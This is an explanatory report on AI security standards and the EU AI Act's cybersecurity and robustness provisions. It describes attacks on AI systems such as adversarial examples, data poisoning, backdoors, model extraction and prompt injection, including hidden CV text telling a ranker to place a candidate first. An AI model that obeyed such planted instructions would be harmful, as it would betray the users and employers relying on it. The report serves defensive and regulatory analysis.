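# Cybersecurity Standards for AI Systems, ENISA and the International Standards Bodies

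## What is an AI security standard, and what does it protect against?

An AI security standard is a technical document that sets out how to protect an AI system against attack. EU law defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Examples include spam filters, chatbots and programs that rank job applicants. These systems run on ordinary computers, so they share the usual security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also learn their behaviour from data, which creates additional weaknesses. An attacker can change a system's behaviour by tampering with that data, and even an attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs may be able to fool the system or extract private information from it. AI security standards mostly concern these additional weaknesses.

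Much of the European work exists because of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to withstand attack, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

Several organisations write these documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for use worldwide and work on AI in a joint committee. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and their joint committee JTC 21 writes European AI standards. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a technical committee on securing AI. In the US, the government's National Institute of Standards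 and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI security.

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, was set up in 2004. It supports EU policy, works with the member states, and studies and comments on AI standards that other organisations write. Because it often comes up in discussions of these standards, it is easily mistaken for a standards body.

### The security of AI, in a narrow and a broad sense

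*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for ENISA (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), distinguishes three meanings of "AI and cybersecurity": using AI to defend computer systems, using AI to attack them, and protecting AI systems themselves. An AI security standard covers only the last of these. It applies when a criminal tricks a bank's language model into revealing a customer's data, but not when a criminal uses a language model to write malware.

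In the narrow sense, cybersecurity of AI means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system's components, data and processes throughout its life. The broad sense adds the qualities that make a system trustworthy, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and transparency. Bezombes and colleagues adopted the narrow sense but kept the broad one in view, which is reasonable because measures that make a system trustworthy can also help secure it. A person who watches a system for everyday mistakes may also notice when an attack makes it behave oddly, and records of where training data came from help with both quality control and detecting tampering.

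The main European draft, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), defines AI security narrowly. It leaves data governance and human oversight to other documents. It also excludes conventional security for the underlying computers, though that security still has to be in place.

### What attackers go after

Security engineers sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of these terms from ISO/IEC 27000, the international vocabulary of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and processes can get information. Integrity is "accuracy and completeness". Availability means that authorised users can access and use something on demand. In a hospital's records system, a leaked file breaches confidentiality, a falsified blood type breaches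 integrity, and a crashed server breaches availability.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, applies the same scheme to machine learning. It puts confidentiality under the heading "privacy", because researchers in the field use that word both for theft of the model and for leaks about the people in its training data.

The best-known attack on **integrity** is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. NIST describes researchers who caused a classifier to misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and others who printed eyeglass frames that made a facial recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

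Finding the right alteration is an optimisation problem. In a version from 2013, the attacker starts with an image *x*, picks a wrong label *t*, and searches for the smallest change *δ* such that the model labels *x* + *δ* as *t*. An attacker with full access to the model can compute which changes to the image move the output towards *t* fastest, and apply them. Without that access, the attack is harder but still practical. For example, the attacker can build the adversarial example against a different model and then try it on the target, since the same alteration often works on both.

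Unlike evasion, data poisoning changes the model itself, by tampering with its training data. If a spammer gets a few thousand junk messages labeled "legitimate" into a spam filter's training set, the filter learns to let similar messages through. Spam filters were among the first targets, with attacks published from 2008. In a subtler variant, called a backdoor, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small yellow square, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model works normally on clean images but misclassifies images with the square, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

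Standards differ on which data can be involved in data poisoning. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, uses the term for malicious data in training sets. CEN-CENELEC's draft also includes data that a system retrieves while running, such as the files a company chatbot searches before it answers. A provider (the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name) could check every training example and still face poisoning under the draft's wider definition.

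Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that someone later builds into a model. For example, a firm might download a free image model and adapt it to inspect welds without knowing that an attacker had planted a backdoor in it. NIST uses the term more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. This includes attacks on federated learning, where many participants train one model together and any of them can submit a malicious update.

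**Confidentiality.** In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain information about the model itself. For example, a competitor might send many thousands of invented applicants to a paid credit-scoring service and train a copy of its model on the scores. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, learning that a named person's record was in the training data reveals that the person was a patient there.

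Cryptographic methods can keep the data secret while the model learns from it, as NIST points out, but the finished model may still leak information to anyone who can query it.

**Availability.** Attackers design some inputs only to exhaust computing time. NIST calls these energy-latency attacks, and they require only the ability to send queries. For instance, a person might submit text that forces a translation service to do far more work than normal for its length, which delays other users and raises the operator's costs. Attackers can also use poisoning to make a model useless to everybody, rather than to plant one specific error.

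In a **prompt injection** attack, the attacker places instructions in a model's input to divert the model from its intended use. CEN-CENELEC calls the attack direct when the attacker gives the instructions to the system, and indirect when the system reads them in other material, such as a web page. A job applicant who hides the line "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV is attempting an indirect attack on integrity. A hidden line that told an email assistant to forward its owner's messages to a stranger would attack confidentiality, and one that kept the assistant from answering at all would attack availability. NIST lists prompt injection under all three headings and under misuse, a fourth heading that it uses only for generative AI and that covers attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on a model.

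So the three properties describe the harm and not the technique. A provider cannot buy one defence for integrity and consider integrity done.

### Attacks, accidents and the word "robustness"

Snow on a stop sign can make a car's vision system misread it, and so can a vandal's stickers. The AI Act deals with accidents like the first and attacks like the second in separate paragraphs of Article 15. One covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the next covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets "robustness" in the Act as covering unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" as covering deliberate ones. The Act's preamble supports this interpretation, since recital 75 explains "technical robustness" through faults and unexpected situations, while recital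 76 defines cybersecurity by reference to "malicious third parties".

Machine-learning researchers make this distinction differently, if they make it at all. NIST calls the ability to withstand attacks "robustness" and excludes accidental flaws from its taxonomy, which is nearly the reverse of the Act's usage. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group the European Commission appointed, grouped resilience to attack with accuracy and reliability under "technical robustness and safety".

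"Robust" is used in both cases because the engineer is asking whether the output stays acceptable when the input changes, and the mathematics does not depend on who or what changed it. The evidence does, because snow falls independently of the model, whereas an attacker searches for a pattern that breaks it. Good performance in snow is therefore weak evidence of good performance against an attacker's stickers, and a claim that a system is "robust" means little unless it specifies which kinds of change the system can withstand.

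### Standards, specifications, reports and laws

ISO describes an International Standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A technical specification covers work that is still developing, or on which members do not yet agree. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects feedback, and may later turn it into a full standard. A technical report is purely informative and may contain survey data or describe the state of the art.

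ETSI sets out its AI security requirements in a standard, EN 304 223. A technical specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating a system against those requirements, and a technical report, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement them.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, state that deviation from a requirement is not permissible. If a standard says "The provider shall record the origin of all training data", a provider without records is in breach of the standard. If the verb were "should", the same provider would only have failed to follow a recommendation. ETSI's drafters are not allowed to use "must" except in direct citation.

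The word "shall" in a standard binds only those who undertake to follow the standard, unless a law or contract says otherwise. Guidance is weaker still. For example, NIST states that its taxonomy creates no legal requirement. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also uses "shall", but because it is law, it binds providers of high-risk systems whether or not they agree to it.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

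EU law links voluntary standards to binding law through harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, these are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI develops at the Commission's request. Companies can use them to show that they comply with EU legislation, but the legal benefit depends on the Commission publishing the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) requires officials to check before publication that the standard meets the legal conditions.

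Once the standard is published, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show by its own means that it complies with the law. A small firm might have to argue from first principles that its defences against poisoning are "appropriate", the Act's word, so following the standard will usually look cheaper.

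Harmonised standards matter more in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, legislators cited the delay in preparing standards as one cause of a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

Having "EN" in its name is not enough to give a standard the presumption of conformity, and a draft does not have it either. The Commission requested prEN 18282, but the May 2026 draft was released for comment with a warning on its cover that it is not yet a European Standard.

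The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support the paragraph of Article 15 on attacks. Even after its publication in the Official Journal, a provider that followed it fully would gain no presumption about accuracy or about resilience to accidental faults. KAN warns users of standards in general that a reference in the Official Journal does not guarantee coverage of every necessary aspect. The presumption gives a provider a way to show that it has met a legal duty, but it does not mean that attacks will fail. In the case of prEN 18282, its drafters state that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

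## Why are standards for ordinary software not enough for machine learning?

ISO and IEC wrote standards on security and quality long before they were asked for one on AI, and providers of AI systems can follow most of them today. These standards help, but they leave gaps because of how machine learning works.

### What the general standards cover

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages security (ISO/IEC, 2022). A firm that adopts it has to set up policies and procedures for finding its information security risks, deciding how to treat each one, and checking that the treatment works. The requirements are written for organisations of every type and size, so a hospital and a games studio follow the same text, and neither can claim conformity if it skips a requirement in the main clauses. A companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, lists generic security controls, which are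 measures that reduce risk, such as restricting who can open a file (ISO/IEC, 2022).

ISO 9001 does a similar job for quality. A firm uses it to show that it can consistently supply products that meet customer and legal requirements. ISO (2026) launched the current edition in September.

Evaluators use ISO/IEC 15408 to assess the security properties of a defined product, or "target of evaluation", such as a smart card or a firewall. ISO/IEC (2026) published the fifth edition in May. Its second part catalogues security functions that many IT products need.

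The newest general standards support the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. EN 40000-1-1 contains the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for managing a product's security risks from design to decommissioning. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the publication date as 18 November 2026 and mentions more than 30 further standards in development. Manufacturers of smart locks, routers and operating systems can all use the principles. But doing so may not give them a presumption of conformity, because there are currently no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2 in the Official Journal, according to *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* by the compliance firm IBF Solutions.

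EN 40000-1-2 was written with conventional code in mind. Its public enquiry draft, CEN/CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), illustrates security by design by recommending memory-safe programming languages and defences against buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. The product-specific drafts have a similar emphasis. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists their subjects, which include browsers, password managers, routers and internet-connected toys. Some of these products may contain a machine-learning model, but none of the 17 categories is for models.

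### ENISA's analysis of 2023

In March 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Bezombes and colleagues assessed for ENISA how far general standards could secure AI. They reasoned that AI is "in its essence software", so whatever applies to software can apply to AI if someone explains how. They judged ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ISO 9001 especially relevant to integrity and availability. ISO 9001 helps with integrity because data is harder to poison when a firm controls its quality.

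Data poisoning is the main example of a problem that guidance could solve. Quality standards for software already include measures against data manipulation but do not mention poisoning, so an engineer looking for help with it may not realise that the measures apply. A short document explaining that poisoning is a form of data manipulation would at least partly fix this.

They then asked whether existing standards plus guidance would be sufficient, and found a series of limits.

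ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 set requirements for organisations, but the right defences depend on the system. A face-recognition gate has to cope with people who wear disguises, and a spam filter with spammers who reword their messages. An auditor can confirm that a firm has a sound procedure for assessing risks without testing either product. Bezombes and colleagues suggested ISO/IEC 15408 and an ETSI method of threat analysis for individual systems, so older standards partly fill this gap. AI can also involve specialised hardware and infrastructure, which need their own guidance.

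Many models are opaque, which hinders the usual methods of software quality assurance. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read a line such as "refuse the loan if income is below 20,000" and judge whether the rule is right. A neural network may contain millions of numerical weights instead of readable rules like this.

If reviewers cannot read the model, they have to test it, and the **input space** is too large to test exhaustively. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but testers can often group them. If the code treats everyone aged 18 to 64 alike, a few tests cover the whole range. Grouping works badly for a neural network, because two images that look identical to a person can get different labels.

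That sensitivity to small changes is easiest to see in a very simple classifier. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", a negative total means "dog", and most images score within a few units of zero. Changing one pixel value by 0.01, which nobody would notice, moves the total by 0.0001. An attacker who knows the weights can change every value by 0.01 in the direction that moves the total the same way, for a combined shift of about 15. Random noise of the same size typically moves the total by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out, so a tester who tried only random noise would underestimate the attacker's effect by a factor of nearly 400. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this over small changes.

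Bezombes and colleagues also found that firms trace the **lineage** of data and components poorly. Training data may come from many sources and go through several transformations, and developers often build on models that someone else trained. If a supplier announces that one batch of images was poisoned, a firm without good records cannot tell which of its products were trained on that batch. Several of ETSI's new drafts require a software bill of materials, which Poireault describes as a machine-readable inventory of software dependencies. Such an inventory would list the code library that loads a model, but not necessarily the photographs used to train it. The problem may lie more in firms' practice than in missing standards, since Bezombes and colleagues conclude that several standards and drafts cover traceability well.

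Metrics and tests were incomplete. If users know how often a classifier is normally right, they can treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a possible attack. This works better against large-scale attacks than targeted ones, because a single altered image hardly changes the average. Even this check needs accurately defined metrics, and whether anyone can define them well enough for robustness is a hard question.

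**Continuous learning**, in which a system retrains itself on data it receives in use, undermines earlier validation because test results describe only the model that was tested. If a fraud detector updates itself every night, then by the end of the week customers are using a model that nobody has assessed, and a fraudster may have supplied some of the data. The remedy would be to check the data, reassess the risks and revalidate the model continuously. Bezombes and colleagues considered this possible in principle but still a subject of research. They also noted that nobody had settled how often a system must retrain to count as learning continuously.

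Finally, some defences were **too immature to standardise**. Researchers were still working on how to resist adversarial examples and data poisoning, and often could not compare their results, so it was unclear which defences worked under what conditions. Standards bodies could write first versions, as ISO and IEC had done in a 2021 technical report on the robustness of neural networks, but would probably have to revise them regularly. This mattered for the draft AI Act, whose article on cybersecurity named both attacks.

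Better record-keeping could largely solve the lineage problem, and a system-level evaluation could supplement an organisation's certificate. But sensitivity is a property of the models, so a standards committee cannot remove it.

### The eight recommendations

The first recommendation was that everyone involved agree on terms, including names for the types of attack. ETSI and CEN-CENELEC still define data poisoning differently, so this work is unfinished.

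Three recommendations were for standards bodies:

- Write guidance on applying software security standards to AI, and keep track of areas where the technology is not ready.
- Reflect the particular features of machine learning in standards, including metrics, tests and lineage.
- Set up links between cybersecurity committees and AI committees.

The last of these responded to a risk of duplication. Bezombes and colleagues cited a survey that had already found more than 250 documents on AI standards, and they warned that the two kinds of committee could produce rival standards for the same quality, such as robustness.

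The other four concerned preparation for the AI Act:

- Base security requirements on an analysis of each system, with standards for particular sectors where needed.
- Fund research on defences and promote common benchmarks.
- Develop standards for the tools and competence of the people who assess AI systems.
- Keep the AI Act consistent with the EU's other cybersecurity laws.

So ENISA recommended both guidance on existing standards and new content for machine learning. It did not say how much of the problem each would solve.

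### A certified firm and a fooled classifier

A firm might sell insurers a classifier that sorts photographs of damaged cars into "repair" and "write-off". Even if the firm holds a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a claimant with a scratched door could alter the photograph by an amount no person would notice and cause the classifier to label the car a write-off.

It is hard to say which control failed. The claimant used a legitimate account to upload an ordinary image file through the proper form, so access control and malware scanning would not have blocked it. The program contained no coding error and performed every multiplication correctly. The claimant worked out how to alter the image on a different, publicly available model, without stealing the target model or tampering with its training data.

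The risk assessment is the part most likely to catch the attack. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the firm to assess its information security risks, and an auditor might fault it for overlooking adversarial examples. But the firm could have considered them, judged the risk acceptable, recorded the decision and kept its certificate. Or its security team might have treated wrong labels as a quality problem and left them to the quality team, which works under ISO 9001. If the quality team had promised insurers that the classifier would be right on 97% of photographs, it would still be meeting that promise, and both teams would have missed the attack while following their standards properly.

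A researcher who then finds the same weakness may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features (2025)*, a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Adversarial examples were in scope 80% of the time, compared with 90% for model extraction and 71% for prompt injection. Because so few vendors mention AI security, those percentages presumably describe only the policies that state whether that attack is in scope.

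If the firm does accept reports, it can try to follow the process in prEN 40000-1-3, the draft standard on handling vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act. iTeh's *December 2025* (2025), a summary from a website that sells standards, lists the phases as preparation, receipt, verification, remediation, release and monitoring after release. This draft may have more legal weight than the published principles because IBF Solutions expects the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal.

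Verification is easy because the firm only has to run the altered photograph through the classifier, but remediation is much harder. A programmer can often fix a buffer overflow by adding a line of code that checks the length of the input, and can show from the code that no overlong input will get past the check. The car classifier has no faulty line of code to correct. The firm could retrain it on the altered photograph with the correct label, but the claimant could then search for a different alteration. Retraining on a large number of altered photographs would make attacks harder but not rule them out. Either way, the new model may also give different answers on unaltered photographs, so the insurers would have to test it again before relying on it.

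The most dependable remedy may not require changing the model. The firm could limit how many photographs one account can submit, or the insurer could have a person inspect every car before paying for a write-off. These measures would limit the damage from a wrong label, but the classifier would still be as easy to fool as before.

### Does a CVE identifier fit?

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, it often gets an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The identifier lets vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw, and helps customers check whether an update fixes it.

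NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models in most cases. NVIDIA proposes testing whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. Adversarial examples fail both tests, according to NVIDIA, because the model applied its weights as trained and attackers can fool other models in the same way. NVIDIA therefore places the fault in the application that let the hostile input through.

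NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed them on.

The comparison with SQL injection is useful for deciding who is responsible, but less useful for finding a remedy. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with a well-understood method, keeping the user's text separate from the commands, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell maliciously altered photographs from ordinary ones. Saying the application should have detected the altered photograph makes the application's developer responsible for the problem without offering a solution.

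The firm in the car example sells a complete product, not just a file of weights, so NVIDIA's position also allows for a CVE identifier there. But the entry would be unusual because it might list every version as affected and none as fixed. Competitors' classifiers might be vulnerable to the same alteration, and each would then need a nearly identical entry.

An identifier fits some cases well. Some attacks hide malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when a program loads the file. The flaw is in the loading software, and developers can patch it like any other. NVIDIA also makes a narrow exception for models that an attacker has backdoored through poisoned training data. The poisoned weights are one identifiable file, so users who receive a warning know exactly what to delete.

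*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems (2021)*, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, took a more favourable view. It was a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms and individual trained models received CVE identifiers. Academic researchers knew about many algorithm flaws but had no clear way to tell the people who run systems built on those algorithms. Identifiers could help to provide one, which would be useful even without a patch. For example, an insurer that reads "this product mislabels slightly altered photographs" can start checking write-offs by hand the same day.

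A vulnerability entry for an algorithm might stay open for decades, because it would describe a weakness of a whole method. Separate entries for each model could number many thousands and have nearly identical text. Part of the difficulty, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, is that a model's behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's logic. Vulnerabilities in models are therefore often harder to pin down than those in ordinary software, even when they are easy to exploit.

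Vulnerability catalogues for AI have so far been small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems (2026)* counted 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023. The database focuses on weaknesses from the development phase and does not currently cover deployment.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, the "flaw", which covers any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker and whether or not anyone has come to harm. The altered car photograph fits this definition. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little consistency. One form had 7 fields and another 53, and most asked only for the name of the model, although developers also need the version and how the reporter got access to it. Anthropic, Google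 and OpenAI accept reports only about their own systems, so a researcher who finds one input that fools several companies' models has to report it several times. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one machine-readable report to several developers and databases at once, which suits flaws that many models share.

Better reporting would get the warning to the insurers, the ones who can add a human check, even though the car classifier would still have no patch.

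### Guidance or new standards?

There is a reasonable case for issuing guidance alone, without new standards. ISO/IEC 27001 does not restrict a firm to a fixed list of threats, so a good guide to attacks on AI would help firms include adversarial examples in their risk assessments without any change to the standard. Many attacks on AI products also exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords or unsafe loading software, and ordinary controls work against these. Each additional standard costs firms money and increases the risk that committees will contradict each other.

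Guidance would have helped the firm in the car example, because its security team would have known about adversarial examples and might have told insurers to check expensive claims by hand. But the firm could have read the guidance, accepted the risk and changed nothing. Under the draft of EN 40000-1-2, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account applicable standards, the product's likely use and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the state of the art offers no dependable defence, a manufacturer can easily argue for accepting a great deal of risk, and an assessor who objected would have no agreed test to cite.

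A new standard can fill some of these gaps. It can require a provider to test against named attacks and publish the results, to record where data and components came from, and to repeat the tests after retraining. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. Under such a standard, the car firm would have had to test the product against altered photographs before selling it, and the insurers would have seen how often the attacks succeeded.

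A new standard cannot supply a defence that researchers have not found. If a committee sets a pass mark too early, firms may design their models to pass one particular test while an attacker uses another method. If it asks for "appropriate" measures instead, the assessor faces the same difficulty as before.

New standards are therefore needed most for testing, record-keeping and disclosure, where a committee can write requirements that an assessor can check. Guidance on the existing standards will usually be enough for stolen passwords and unsafe software. A standard can make providers measure how vulnerable a system is to a determined attacker and limit the consequences, but removing the vulnerability is still a research problem. CEN-CENELEC and ETSI have both decided to write separate documents for AI. CEN-CENELEC's draft assumes that conventional security is already in place, so a provider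 that follows it will also need the older standards or something equivalent.

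## What does EU law require of AI security and robustness?

The AI Act would probably not require the firm with the car-damage classifier to defend it against altered photographs. Article 15, the Act's main provision on security and robustness, applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not assessing car repairs. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. The provider of a CV sorter therefore has to comply with Article 15. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

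### Accuracy and accidents

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) classifies six of the eight requirements it counts in Article 15 as addressing risks specific to AI, compared with only two of the 16 in Article 13, which covers transparency.

The first of the five paragraphs in Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. A CV sorter that ranked people well at launch but got worse as job titles changed could breach this requirement even if nobody attacked it. The paragraph sets no order of priority among the three qualities, although they can conflict. For example, training a model on altered inputs makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary inputs.

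The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity by name and sets no deadline.

The third requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a system that rejects everybody is correct for 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95%, but its recall, the share of suitable applicants it finds, is zero. An employer who saw only the accuracy figure might buy a useless product. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect.

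The fourth paragraph covers accidents. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. For instance, if a job board changed its date format, the CV sorter might read ten years of experience as one. Providers must take technical and organisational measures. They may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, but a second copy of the same model would misread the dates in the same way, so it would be better to hand the applications to a person.

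This paragraph also covers **feedback loops** in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a CV sorter favours graduates of one university. The employer interviews and hires more of them, the provider retrains the system on the hiring records, and the next version favours that university even more. Providers have to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. One way is to have recruiters choose some interviewees without the system, so that the new training data includes people it would have rejected.

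### The attacks that Article 15 names

The fifth paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against five things:

- **Data poisoning.** An agency that supplies old CVs for training could falsely mark its own candidates as successful hires.
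- **Model poisoning.** The pre-trained language model that reads the CVs could contain a backdoor that raises the score of any CV with a certain phrase in it.
- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion.** An applicant could add invisible text that pushes up the score.
- **Confidentiality attacks.** A competitor could copy the model through its outputs, or find out whose CVs the provider used to train it.
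- **Model flaws.** The Act does not define these, and a flaw is not an attack at all, although it may make one possible.

The 2021 proposal for the Act named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators added the other two during negotiations. They did not add prompt injection, but even if the invisible text on the CV is a prompt injection, it could still fit the Act's description of adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The list is not exhaustive, so a provider cannot ignore an attack just because the list omits it.

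Providers must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. Against the dishonest agency, that could mean vetting suppliers, searching the data for suspicious patterns, withdrawing the affected model, retraining it on clean data, and limiting how much data any one supplier can contribute.

The wording is awkward in places. Confidentiality attacks fit less well in the sentence that introduces the duty than in the list, because a competitor who copies the model does not alter its use, outputs or performance. Whether a job applicant counts as an "unauthorised third party" is also debatable, since employers invite applicants to submit CVs. The sensible reading is that applicants are authorised to apply but not to manipulate the ranking.

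According to Recital 76, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, attackers can also exploit the computers and networks an AI system runs on, so providers should take that infrastructure into account as appropriate.

### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

"Appropriate" concerns how much protection a system needs, and "where appropriate" concerns whether it needs a particular measure at all. A provider that trains its own model from scratch has no pre-trained component to poison, so it can skip measures against model poisoning, but it could not skip measures against adversarial examples merely because they are expensive. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and under Article 8 the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art also matter.

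The Act sets no numerical thresholds for cybersecurity, which leaves much for providers to decide. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that covers which quantitative indicators the provider used to assess cybersecurity, which thresholds on those indicators count as appropriate, and how the security measures affect the other legal requirements. One provider might accept a CV sorter that invisible text fools in 5% of attempts, and another might accept 20%. Both could call the result appropriate, and an authority that disagreed would have no figure in the law to cite.

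There are good reasons for the Act's vagueness. An error rate that is tolerable in exam scoring might be unacceptable in surgery, and any figure that legislators chose in 2024 could be out of date by now. Standards are meant to supply the missing detail, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) judged the Act's robustness provisions insufficiently specified and found it very uncertain how much the standards would add.

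### Where the law departs from machine-learning usage

Nolte and colleagues read the Act as dealing with attacks under "cybersecurity", whereas machine-learning researchers call resistance to attack "adversarial robustness". On this reading, a finding that a model has high adversarial robustness is evidence under Article 15(5), which covers cybersecurity, rather than Article 15(4), which covers robustness.

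Accidental faults and deliberate attacks are easy to confuse. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts data drift, adversarial attacks and component malfunctions under one heading, "technical robustness and safety". Its checks for resilience and reliability include stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately inject faults into a running system. These checks are sensible, but they mostly imitate accidents, so a provider that ran only these would know little about how the system copes with an attacker.

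The classification also changes what the provider has to do. The law requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, while technical solutions against attacks need only be "appropriate". Under a literal reading, a car's vision system would have to meet a stricter standard for snow on a stop sign than for a vandal's stickers. Legislators may not have intended this, since attacks can do just as much harm.

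Nolte and colleagues also point out that the paragraph on accidents requires organisational measures, while the one on attacks mentions only technical solutions. The omission is odd, because some of the best defences are organisational, such as vetting data suppliers or having a person check important decisions. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282*, may partly make up for it, since its scope includes both organisational and technical solutions.

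The AI Act's usage also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which sets out ENISA's mandate. That law defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or harm their users. This definition would include an accidental flood in a data centre, which the AI Act would treat as a matter of robustness.

Providers may not know which paragraph applies. If a CV sorter suddenly ranks people strangely, the cause could be a corrupted file or poisoned data, and the provider has to investigate to find out. It makes sense to monitor for both together and test for them separately.

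### The whole system or each component?

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, examined the cybersecurity requirement in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, sets out four guiding principles.

First, the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, not directly to the model or other internal components. A CV sorter, for example, consists of a language model plus software that reads files, stores scores and shows them to recruiters. If someone can fool the model, the provider may still be able to comply by removing invisible text before it reaches the model and having a recruiter read every shortlisted CV.

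Second, the provider must carry out a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account, which applies the general requirement to particular parts of the product. For the CV sorter, the assessment might show that anyone can submit a file but only three employees can change the training data, which suggests where to spend money first.

Third, providers should combine established security practices with AI-specific controls throughout the system's life. ENISA similarly considers general standards useful but insufficient.

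The last principle is that there are limits to how well anyone can currently secure AI models. The Joint Research Centre concluded that a system with a vulnerable model may still comply if other measures reduce the risk enough. But this may not be possible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, and those systems could not lawfully go on the market until effective controls exist. So "appropriate" security has a minimum, and a provider cannot sell a system that falls below it on the grounds that no defence exists.

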